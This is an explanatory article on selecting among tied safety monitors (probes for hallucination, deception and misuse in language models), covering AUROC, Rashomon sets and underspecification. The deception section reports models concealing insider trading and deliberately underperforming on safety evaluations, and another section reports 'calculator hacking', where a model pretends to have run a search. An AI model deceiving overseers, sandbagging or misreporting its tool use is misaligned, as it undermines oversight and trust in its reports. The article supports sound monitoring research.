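# Choosing among equally accurate safety monitors when in-distribution tests cannot tell them apart

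## What is a safety monitor, and where do equally good candidates come from?

A safety monitor is a detector that runs alongside a large language model and scores the model's input, output or internal state for problems such as hallucination, deception, uncertainty about its answer or attempted misuse. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as any trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model. A monitor returns a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system might block the answer, warn the user or send the transcript to a human reviewer.

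Monitors are in everyday use. OpenAI runs misalignment monitoring on all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Google has put monitors for cyberattack requests into its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

Some kinds of monitor are so easy to build that a team usually ends up with hundreds or thousands of candidates. Many of them do equally well on the team's test data but can behave quite differently on data the team does not have yet, so it matters which one the team picks.

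### What a monitor can read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first converts each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises each list, using that list and the lists for earlier tokens. A final step turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The lists for each token at each layer are the model's activations, and a single list usually holds thousands of numbers.

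Some monitors read only text, and these are often language models prompted to judge a transcript. Kramár and colleagues point out that a judge as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of running the service. A probe is a much smaller classifier that developers train on the monitored model's activations. The model has to compute these anyway, so the only extra expense is running the probe. In the Gemini work, the best probes did about as well as prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

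### Hallucination, deception and uncertainty

A hallucination detector looks for plausible content that is false or unsupported. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built one for invented names, dates and citations. They asked language models thousands of factual questions on topics such as court cases and biographies. A stronger model with web search then marked each name, date or citation in the answers as supported or not. They used these labels to train a probe that estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented item. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a version whose training also slightly adjusted the language model caught about 70% of the invented items while wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones. Obeso and colleagues consider that too weak for high-stakes use. The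 labels were also imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling pipeline found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

Deception differs from falsehood, because a model can state a falsehood in good faith. A deception detector looks for signs that the model is misleading someone on purpose, or at least saying what it has grounds to know is false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train one. Researchers insert a simple factual sentence, such as one about the blue whale, as the model's reply twice, once under an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once under an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The words of the reply are identical, so the probe has to learn from the activations which instruction was in force. Natarajan and colleagues also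 drop the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot rely on whether the completed sentence is true.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes with training data this simple on more realistic cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in safety evaluations. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They still called the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

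An uncertainty estimator measures how spread out the model's predictions are, regardless of whether the answer is correct. The simplest one multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer and treats a low product as a warning. It needs no labels or training, but its score depends on wording as well as meaning. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer but share almost no tokens. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and computing −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. With ten samples, the entropy is 0 if all of them mean ten cents and 0.69 if five mean ten cents and five mean five cents.

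Developers often use such scores to look for hallucinations, but a model can be consistently wrong. Liang and colleagues give an example of a mathematics question where the sampled answers agree but are all wrong. Partly for that reason, many newer estimators are probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers.

### From activations to a flag

The simplest probe is linear. Let h be the list of activations, w a list of weights of the same length, and b a single number. Then

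score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w·h means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose h had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2. The products are 2, −0.5 and −1, which add up to 0.5. Adding b gives 0.7, and the sigmoid of 0.7 is about 0.67.

The weights are learned from examples labelled 1 for a bad case and 0 for a good one. Training penalises the probe by −ln(score) on each bad case and by −ln(1 − score) on each good case, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. To lower the penalty, each training step changes every weight in proportion to (label − score) × activation. If the example above is a bad case and the step size is 0.1, one step raises its score from 0.67 to 0.71. Repeating this over the whole training set yields the final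 w and b. Training sets vary a lot in size. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts, while *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) trained each of its uncertainty probes on 1,800 examples.

Developers usually want one score for a whole answer, so they use a pooling rule to combine its tokens. Common rules are averaging over the tokens, taking only the last one, and taking the highest-scoring one. The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and w·h + b is 8 for each of 5 malicious tokens and −1 for each of the other 995. The average is −0.96, which gives a score below 0.3, while the maximum is 8, which gives a score very close to 1. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging diluted the signal in long prompts in this way, and designed probes around the maximum to avoid it. However, one stray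 high-scoring token in a long harmless document is enough to set off a probe that uses the maximum.

Last comes the threshold. The monitor flags every case whose score exceeds it.

### Training, validation and deployment data

Training data determine the monitor's weights. Validation data are labelled examples that the developer holds back from training to compare candidates and set the threshold. Deployment data are the unlabelled inputs that the monitor receives once it is running.

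Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source, task, format or population. For example, the Gemini researchers trained and validated their probes without any long prompts or known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse), then tested them on both.

Training data can differ from test data to varying degrees. For each test set, Stacey and colleagues compare five training regimes, which range from training on the same dataset, through training on other datasets for the same task, to training on a single dataset for a different task, such as summaries when the test set consists of questions.

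Deployment data usually drift away from any data the developer already has. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use real ChatGPT conversations, which are about as good a record of past use as anyone has. They still warn that new applications, world events, new tools and seasonal habits can make future traffic differ from the sample.

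### How to score a monitor

The usual yardstick is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A small example needs no software:

| Answer | Truth | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | hallucinated | 0.92 |
| B | hallucinated | 0.71 |
| C | correct | 0.65 |
| D | hallucinated | 0.40 |
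| E | correct | 0.30 |
| F | correct | 0.12 |

Three bad answers and three good ones make nine pairs of one bad and one good answer. A outscores all three good answers, and so does B. D outscores E and F but loses to C. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.87 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, and the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored between 0.96 and 0.999.

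AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure how well a monitor performs at a particular threshold. Two other numbers do. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of bad cases that it fails to flag. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor in the table flags A, B and C. It misses D, one of the three bad cases, and wrongly flags C, one of the three good cases, so both rates are one third. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 reduces the miss rate to zero without changing the false-alarm rate. Raising it to 0.68 removes the false alarm, but the monitor still misses D.

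### Why rare events make false alarms dominate

Half the answers in the table are bad. In real traffic the base rate, meaning the share of cases that are bad, is far lower. Williams and colleagues used automated graders to estimate that 267.7 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.2 contained fabricated facts. They estimated that 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

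Suppose a monitor has a 10% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate. Those are roughly the figures for the best detector from Obeso and colleagues, although theirs count single names and dates, not whole replies. At the GPT-5.2 rate, 2,677 of a million replies contain a fabricated fact, and the monitor catches about 1,874 of them. It also flags 10% of the 997,323 clean replies, or about 99,732, so fewer than 2 in 100 of its flags are correct.

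Even a much better monitor has this problem. With a 1% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, a monitor checking a million replies for calculator hacking would catch 334 of the 352 cases but also raise 9,996 false alarms.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar calculation for defences against deceptive calls. With one attack per thousand interactions, a defence that leaves 99.9% of harmless interactions alone is right in 47.4% of its interventions. This share, the precision, varies more than tenfold across the base rates in the paper, while the defence's AUROC would stay the same. Since nobody knows the base rate exactly in advance, the paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. It also cautions that false-alarm rates depend on which harmless cases the tester picks, and that deliberately difficult ones can make a monitor look worse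 than it would on ordinary traffic.

A developer who compares two monitors by AUROC alone misses much of what users and reviewers will notice. A live monitor runs at one threshold, usually a strict one, where a difference of half a percentage point in the false alarm rate can mean thousands of extra flags a day on a busy service.

### Counting the candidates

Building any monitor requires choosing which features to read, which layer to take them from, how to pool them, what training data to use, where to get the labels, what type of classifier to train, and which random seed to use (the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights). One full set of these choices is a configuration.

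Thirty layers, 4 pooling methods, 3 label sources and 10 seeds give 30 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 3,600 configurations with one training set and one type of classifier. Two training sets and three classifier types would bring the total to 21,600. A team could plausibly train them all, because it can compute the activations once, store them and reuse them for each new probe.

Published experiments have already trained thousands of candidate monitors. Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 uncertainty probes, varying the layer, the type of feature and the classifier. They also compared six pooling methods and two sources of labels: an automatic measure of agreement with a reference answer, and a language model's verdict. Natarajan and colleagues had 57 pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, 12 sets of facts, five rules for selecting tokens and three layers, which gives 10,260 possible combinations.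 They trained 2,000 probes.

Not every choice creates a meaningfully different candidate. A linear probe trained to convergence on fixed data reaches much the same weights from any starting point, so ten seeds may produce what is effectively one monitor. But Kramár and colleagues found high variance between seeds for probes with more than one layer of weights, enough to make it worthwhile to train many and keep the best.

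If one candidate stands out on the validation set, the developer can keep that one. With thousands of candidates, it is more likely that many will be nearly tied for the best score, with differences in AUROC too small to mean much. Stacey and colleagues found that several design choices that mattered out-of-distribution had a largely invisible effect in-distribution, so validation scores may not help the developer choose among the top candidates. The developer still has to deploy one, and the data that would distinguish them will only come from users' conversations with the model after release.

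## When do two monitors count as tied?

Two monitors are tied if the difference between their validation scores is too small to matter or too small to distinguish from sampling noise. For example, a gap of 0.002 in AUROC may be real but not worth caring about. A gap of 0.03 would matter a good deal, but it may only reflect which 400 cases ended up in the validation set.

### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that most finite datasets admit many different models of about the same accuracy. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a formal definition. Let F be all the models under consideration, such as every linear probe on layer 20. Let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the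 training data, and let f* be the model with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set with margin θ is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the best probe has a loss of 0.300 and θ is 0.010, every probe with a loss of 0.310 or less belongs to the set. Semenova and her co-authors study such sets partly because large ones may contain simpler models. A developer choosing a monitor would more likely use validation data and could replace the loss with 1 − AUROC.

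Nobody can list every probe within the margin, because probe weights vary continuously and any positive margin admits infinitely many of them. A team has only the probes it trained. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, call such a sample the empirical Rashomon set. (Semenova and colleagues use "empirical" differently, for a set defined by loss on the training data.) The usual way to build the sample is to retrain from different random starts and keep the models within the margin. This can miss many disagreements, because fifty probes that differ only in their random seed may agree on a case where a probe on another layer, or one trained on labels from another source, would disagree.

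### Sampling error sets the margin

The definition leaves θ open, and researchers often just pick a round number such as 1%. A more principled choice starts from how far a score could move if the team had drawn different validation cases. For AUROC, the standard tool is a formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982. With A for the AUROC, m bad cases and n good ones,

variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (m × n)

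Q1 is the chance that two random bad cases both outscore the same good case, and Q2 is the chance that one bad case outscores two random good ones. Both are needed because pairs that share a case are not independent. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A).

For an AUROC of 0.90 on 200 bad and 200 good cases, Q1 is 0.818, Q2 is 0.853 and the variance is 0.000255. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.016, so the 95% range is roughly 0.87 to 0.93. Four times as many cases would halve the standard error.

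Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, used sampling error to set the margin for a tie between medical image classifiers. For each of the 20 combinations of five datasets and four network designs, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. They computed a 95% confidence interval for each model's error rate and counted a model as tied with the most accurate one if their intervals overlapped.

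Only two of the 1,000 models fell outside the margin, partly because the validation sets were small. The breast ultrasound set had 78 validation images, and the best model of one design was wrong on 5.1% of them. Another model had to be wrong on 21.8% before the method could separate the two. With 1,712 images of blood cells, the corresponding figures were 0.7% and 1.8%.

Validation accuracy also predicted test accuracy poorly, and models that did well on one often did badly on the other. Even the model for which the researchers had tuned the learning rate did not stand out from the other 49.

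### Comparing monitors on the same cases

Checking whether two intervals overlap is a blunt test, as Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge. Candidates normally face the same validation cases, so an unusually hard sample lowers all their scores together. That shared luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.016 and the two scores have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

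0.016 × √(2(1 − r))

When r = 0, as it is for monitors tested on separate samples, the standard error of the gap is 0.023, and the gap has to reach about 0.044 to be significant at the 5% level. When r = 0.8, the standard error is 0.010, and a gap of 0.020 is enough.

DeLong's test (1988) estimates the correlation from the data. For each monitor, it calculates the share of good cases that each bad case outscores and the share of bad cases that outscore each good case. The average of either list of shares is that monitor's AUROC. The test then calculates the standard error of the difference between the two AUROCs from how the lists vary together across the monitors.

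McNemar's test does a similar job for yes-or-no verdicts. It ignores cases that both monitors get right or both get wrong, and checks whether the remaining cases split evenly. Suppose monitors A and B judge the same 400 cases. Both are right on 352 and both are wrong on 20, while only A is right on 20 and only B is right on 8. Their accuracies are 93% and 90%, with overlapping confidence intervals. But two equally accurate monitors would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 only about 4% of the time.

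When Lockfisch and colleagues reran their comparison with McNemar's test, many of the ties disappeared. For abdominal CT scans and one network design, only 16.3% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best of the 50 on the validation images. The number of tied candidates therefore depends heavily on the test a team uses. But 85.7% of the models were still indistinguishable from the one with the tuned learning rate. Some of the gap between the two percentages probably comes from choosing the best model as the reference after seeing the scores.

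### The winner's curse

Suppose a team trains 100 monitors that all have a true AUROC of 0.90. Each validation score has a standard error of 0.016, and any two scores have a correlation of 0.8. Four fifths of the variance then moves all the scores up or down together. The rest is independent across monitors, with a standard deviation of 0.016 × √0.2, or about 0.007. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top monitor will score about 0.018 higher than the average one, although it is no better. With 3,600 equal candidates, the expected lead is about 0.026.

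Testing monitors in pairs can still produce false differences. One hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs, and about 250 of those would test as different at the 5% level even if none were. The team can require stronger evidence to allow for the number of comparisons, or it can compare the leading candidates on a second validation set that was not used to select them.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, effectively ran a very large version of this check. He trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, changing only the random seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. He estimated that the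 variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set, so nearly all of the apparent difference between seeds was noise.

Jordan did find real differences in quality among networks trained only briefly and among runs with unstable training. Seeds also showed real differences when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, so two seeds that tie in-distribution may not tie elsewhere.

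The Gemini researchers found it worthwhile to train many seeds of their more complex probes and keep the best, which would be wasted effort if those probes behaved like Jordan's converged networks. A team can tell which case applies to its own monitors by splitting its validation data in half, as Jordan did, and checking whether the monitors that score best on one half also score best on the other.

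### A failure to find a difference is weak evidence of equality

Suppose two monitors differ by 0.005 in AUROC and the standard error of the difference is 0.010. The difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.015 to 0.025, so one monitor might well be 0.02 better than the other. This result therefore does not establish that the monitors are equivalent.

To show equivalence, a team must first decide what difference it would regard as negligible, say 0.01. It then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that the whole interval lies between −0.01 and 0.01. (The 90% level corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end.) In this example the interval runs from −0.011 to 0.021, so the monitors fail the check. On the same assumptions, two truly equal monitors would need about 1,750 bad and 1,750 good cases to have an 80% chance of passing.

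Very large test sets, by contrast, can make even small gaps statistically significant. With 18,000 cases of each kind, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.001, so a gap of 0.003 is significant even though it is well within the margin of 0.01.

A statement that two monitors "performed the same" is not worth much on its own, because almost any two monitors will tie on 20 examples. The reader also needs the number of cases, the interval for the difference and the margin.

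### Easy test sets produce easy ties

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, looked at 26 public datasets for training and testing safety monitors. On 14 of them, they could score a classifier based only on which words occur in the text. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, so words alone can separate good cases from bad fairly well. On seven of the 14, a probe reached 0.90 or more after training on 32 labelled examples. With the largest training sets available, the probe scored between 0.898 and 1.000 on all 14.

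Real differences between monitors are hard to detect when AUROC is close to 1. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.995 puts half as many pairs in the wrong order as one with 0.990. But with 200 cases of each kind, the standard error at 0.990 is about 0.005, as large as the gap between the two monitors. Worse, a monitor that has learned to spot particular words can tie with one that has learned something closer to the property the developer cares about.

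Wu and Wei built six harder datasets from pairs of texts that are identical except for the words that decide the label. In one pair, the texts differ only in whether a man served in the United States Army (true) or the Marine Corps (false). Each dataset has up to a million training labels and a separate test set of 36,000 examples. With that many test examples, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.0017.

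A linear probe and a small neural network reading the same activations remained tied on the true-or-false statements even after Wu and Wei trained both on a million labels. Across 13 language models, the network's AUROC was on average only 0.001 lower than the probe's, and the difference had a spread of about 0.01.

Other comparisons depended on the amount of training data. Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads one layer at the last token with a larger one that reads every layer at every token. On the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the smaller probe was ahead with few labels. The larger probe caught up at about 9,100 labels and then took the lead, but with a million labels that lead was below 0.005. Whether a team calls these probes tied might therefore depend on how many labels it has.

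### A tie on AUROC may not hold at a strict threshold

Two monitors can have identical AUROCs and perform very differently at the threshold the developer sets, as two made-up ones show:

- Monitor X scores 80% of bad cases above every good case, and scatters the other 20% at random among the good ones.
- Monitor Y mixes all the bad cases at random with the top-scoring fifth of the good cases, above the remaining four fifths.

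For both monitors, 80% of the pairs are certain to be in the right order and the other 20% are ordered at random, so both have an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. If each threshold is set to flag 0.1% of good cases, X still catches 80% of the bad cases, but Y catches only 0.5% of them. This is because Y's bad cases are mixed with the top fifth of good cases, and the top 0.1% of all good cases is the top 0.5% of that fifth.

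Real monitors will rarely be this far apart, but a team that plans to run at a 0.1% false-alarm rate should check for a tie at that rate. Heilmann and colleagues adopt a definition of a Rashomon set that allows for this. It uses a list of metrics, each with its own margin, and counts two models as tied only if they are within the margin on every metric. For a monitor, the list might include AUROC, the miss rate at the planned false-alarm rate, and perhaps the miss rate on the type of case that worries the developer most.

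Strict thresholds need a lot of good cases. With 200 of them, the smallest false-alarm rate above zero that a team can observe is 0.5%. Even if a monitor raises no false alarms in the test, its true rate may be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n good cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a monitor that raises none in 3,000 good cases could still have a rate of about 0.1%, or 1,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

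Two monitors with perfect records on those 3,000 cases may also have very different error rates. A monitor with a true error rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance of making no errors on them, and one with a rate of 0.05% still has a 22% chance. Even in Wu and Wei's large test sets, where half of the examples are good, a 0.1% threshold depends on only the 18 highest-scoring good cases.

### Disagreement on single cases

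Monitors can match on every average score and still flag different conversations. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun introduced two measures of this disagreement in 2020. Both compare a baseline model, normally the one the developer intends to deploy, with the others in the Rashomon set. Discrepancy is the largest share of verdicts that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with another model in the set. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one other model in the set disagrees with the baseline.

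Suppose four monitors score ten cases, of which cases 1 to 4 are bad:

| Monitor | Flags | Misses | False alarm | Differs from baseline on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 5 | – |
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 | 6 | 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 2 | 7 | 2, 4, 5, 7 |

Every monitor misses one of the four bad cases and wrongly flags one of the six good cases, so they tie on accuracy, miss rate and false-alarm rate. Replacing the baseline with C changes four of the ten verdicts, more than either of the other swaps, so the discrepancy is 40%. At least one rival disagrees with the baseline on each of cases 2 to 7, and all the monitors agree on the other four, so the ambiguity is 60%.

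Ambiguity is always at least as high as discrepancy. Adding tied models can raise either measure but never lower it, so values from a sample of trained models are lower bounds for the full Rashomon set. Once the team has decided which models are tied, it can also compute both measures on unlabelled traffic.

Two monitors cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates, because one of them must be wrong whenever they give opposite verdicts. In the table, each monitor is wrong on 20% of cases, and C and the baseline disagree on 40%, the maximum. Typical disagreement should be lower. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained, well-calibrated networks disagree about as often as either of them errs.

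In their own experiments, the share of test images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The diagnosis for half of those ultrasound images could therefore depend on a random seed. All 50 models also made the same mistake on some images, so agreement did not prove that a diagnosis was correct.

Singh and Castillo (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They used records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to build simple scoring models that predict who will return. They measured how likely two models from the tied set are to agree on a given person, and calculated the lowest average agreement mathematically possible. The actual agreement was substantially higher than this minimum, even though the models' coefficients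 differed. Many tied candidates may therefore disagree little on familiar data, and a team has to measure how much they disagree.

### When a monitor disagrees with itself

Even one monitor with fixed weights may not give the same verdict twice on the same input. Graphics chips round numbers differently depending on how many requests they process together and how many bits they use for each number, which slightly changes the activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on 768 probes across three language models. The probes classified the sentiment of film reviews and detected spam, which are much easier tasks than most safety monitoring.

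For probes that read the end of the prompt, accuracy moved by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of verdicts flipped between two runs. For probes that read the twentieth token of the model's answer, accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 points even though 2.76% of verdicts flipped, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. AUROC moved by at most 0.0005, and the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate moved by up to 0.34 points.

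Most of the flips came from changes in the generated text. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the language model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs. At the twentieth token, 0.15% of verdicts flipped where the generated tokens matched at every position Khatri checked, compared with 12.9% where they did not. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the number of simultaneous requests flipped no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

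Khatri trained each probe with only one seed, so the experiment does not show whether these flips are more or less common than flips between seeds. He expects safety monitors to be more sensitive, because they run at low false-alarm rates on harder cases.

A team that generates fresh answers for each candidate monitor could mistake this effect for a difference between the monitors. It can avoid this by generating the answers once and scoring every candidate on the same stored activations.

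## Why can tied models behave differently on new data?

Suppose a monitor reads only two features of each answer. The first, t, is 1 if the answer is a hallucination and 0 if it is sound. The second, c, is 1 if the answer is long and 0 if it is short. Length here is a surface cue, meaning a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not the property the monitor is supposed to detect. The monitor computes

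score = w·t + (1 − w)·c

and flags the answer if the score is above 0.5. In the training data, every hallucination happens to be long and every sound answer short. Since t and c always agree, a hallucination scores 1 and a sound answer scores 0 whatever w is. Every w from 0 to 1 therefore gets perfect accuracy on validation data from the same source.

After release, length stops matching the label on 30% of cases. A short hallucination now scores w and a long sound answer scores 1 − w. Monitors with w above 0.5 classify both correctly and remain perfect. Those with w below 0.5 get both wrong, so their accuracy falls to 70%. (If the cue flips equally often in both classes, their AUROC usually falls only to 0.91, because most pairs of good and bad cases are still in the right order.)

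More validation data from the same source would not reveal the difference, because t and c are equal there too. Training does not guarantee a monitor that works, even if the two weights, a and b, can vary freely. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its feature. Since the features are equal, both weights change by the same amount, and the gap between them stays constant until training ends at a + b = 1. Weights that start at 0.4 and 0.2 end at 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a monitor that works. Swapping the starting values gives one that fails. So even a linear probe can depend on its starting weights when two features carry identical information.

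The outcome is sometimes predictable. Suppose the cue takes the values 0 and 3 instead of 0 and 1, and both weights start at zero. The cue's weight then grows three times as fast as the other weight, and each unit of it adds three times as much to the score, so the cue ends up contributing nine tenths of the score for a hallucination. This is a simple case of inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning method to one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, proposes a numerical measure of feature strength to predict which of two correlated features a classifier will follow on new data. Classifiers usually followed the stronger one. Strength depends on the classification method, so two types of classifier may follow different features after training on the same examples.

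### Underspecification

The standard account of this problem is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified if, even with the model design and training data fixed, it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Underspecification is a property of the pipeline that has to return one of these models, while a Rashomon set is a collection of models. Underspecification does harm when the models rely on different things, because the pipeline may return a bad one even if a good one exists.

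One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data can determine only that rate. It is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, but also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. These two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first and under 5% in the second. A separate study of how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish them, while more careful counts of early cases would not. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists do use outside evidence of this kind.

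### When choosing can help

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures caused by underspecification from structural failures, in which getting the best in-distribution score requires a model to use a cue that fails on new data. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, so the most accurate model on those photographs has to use the ink. The ink will be missing if the model is used before a doctor examines the patient.

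The two-feature monitor becomes a structural case if it can read t with only 90% accuracy while length still matches the label perfectly in the training data. A monitor with w above 0.5 then scores 90% on validation, while one with w below 0.5 scores 100%. After release, the first still scores 90%, but the second drops to 70%. The better monitor was never among the candidates tied for the top validation score, so a team that picks from those candidates will always get a bad one.

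Choosing among tied candidates can help a lot when their accuracy on the new data varies. In the original example, with w spread evenly from 0 to 1, a random pick has an expected accuracy of 85% on the new data and an informed pick gets 100%. If all the candidates fail in the same way, choosing among them cannot help, and the team has to change the training data, the features or the training method. To find out whether the candidates differ, a team can train several and test them all on data where the suspected cue no longer matches the label.

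### The experiments of 2020

D'Amour and colleagues first studied simple models, including a purely mathematical one, a neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Training fits only the second layer. With more units than training examples, many second layers fit the data exactly, and the method picks the one with the smallest weights. Two such networks with different random first layers have the same in-distribution error. Yet for either network, one can construct a small shift, the same for every input, that roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. Constructing the shift requires knowing the network, so the result proves that such shifts exist but doesn't show how often they would occur in real data.

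Their genetic experiment is closer to the two-feature example. A polygenic risk score is a linear model that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so the data barely distinguish them, and geneticists usually keep one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by picking different variants from the clusters. All 1,000 did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The correlation between the scores' rankings in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The standard rule for picking variants did slightly better than the other choices on the British participants, but no better on the others. Since these were linear models, a team cannot assume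 that linear probes avoid the problem.

For image recognition, the researchers trained 50 copies of the common network ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. They tested the copies on severely distorted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of images showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
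|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Pixelation made the spread in accuracy more than 20 times as large, but it also lowered average accuracy by 56 points. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of the 50 networks would be about 5 points above the average, so choosing the best seed would have recovered only about a tenth of the loss. A large spread shows that the choice of network matters, but it does not mean that any of the candidates is good enough.

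The effect also appeared in a much larger network, which the researchers fine-tuned 30 times from the same starting checkpoint. Accuracy on the standard photographs averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across the 30 runs. On photographs with altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

### Three checks for underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues look for three things before they attribute a spread to underspecification. First, the spread on the new data should be large compared with the spread on validation data, or with an outside benchmark such as the gap between different model designs.

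They also check whether validation scores predict the results on new data. If the scores do, the models were not really tied, and the team could take the top scorer. For the ImageNet distortions, the correlations were so weak that every confidence interval included zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.22, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.47. For the larger network it was 0.47, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71, so validation accuracy did offer some guidance there.

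Some spread among the models would appear even if errors fell on them at random, so we also need to check whether they differ systematically. On ObjectNet, the spread among the ResNet-50 copies was wider than random errors would normally produce (p = 0.002). On the standard photographs it was not (p = 0.203), which fits Jordan's finding that in-distribution differences between seeds are mostly noise. In a medical example, two classifiers for diabetic eye disease differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Their predicted probabilities were almost equally reliable on the four camera types from the training data, but differed visibly in reliability on a fifth camera type.

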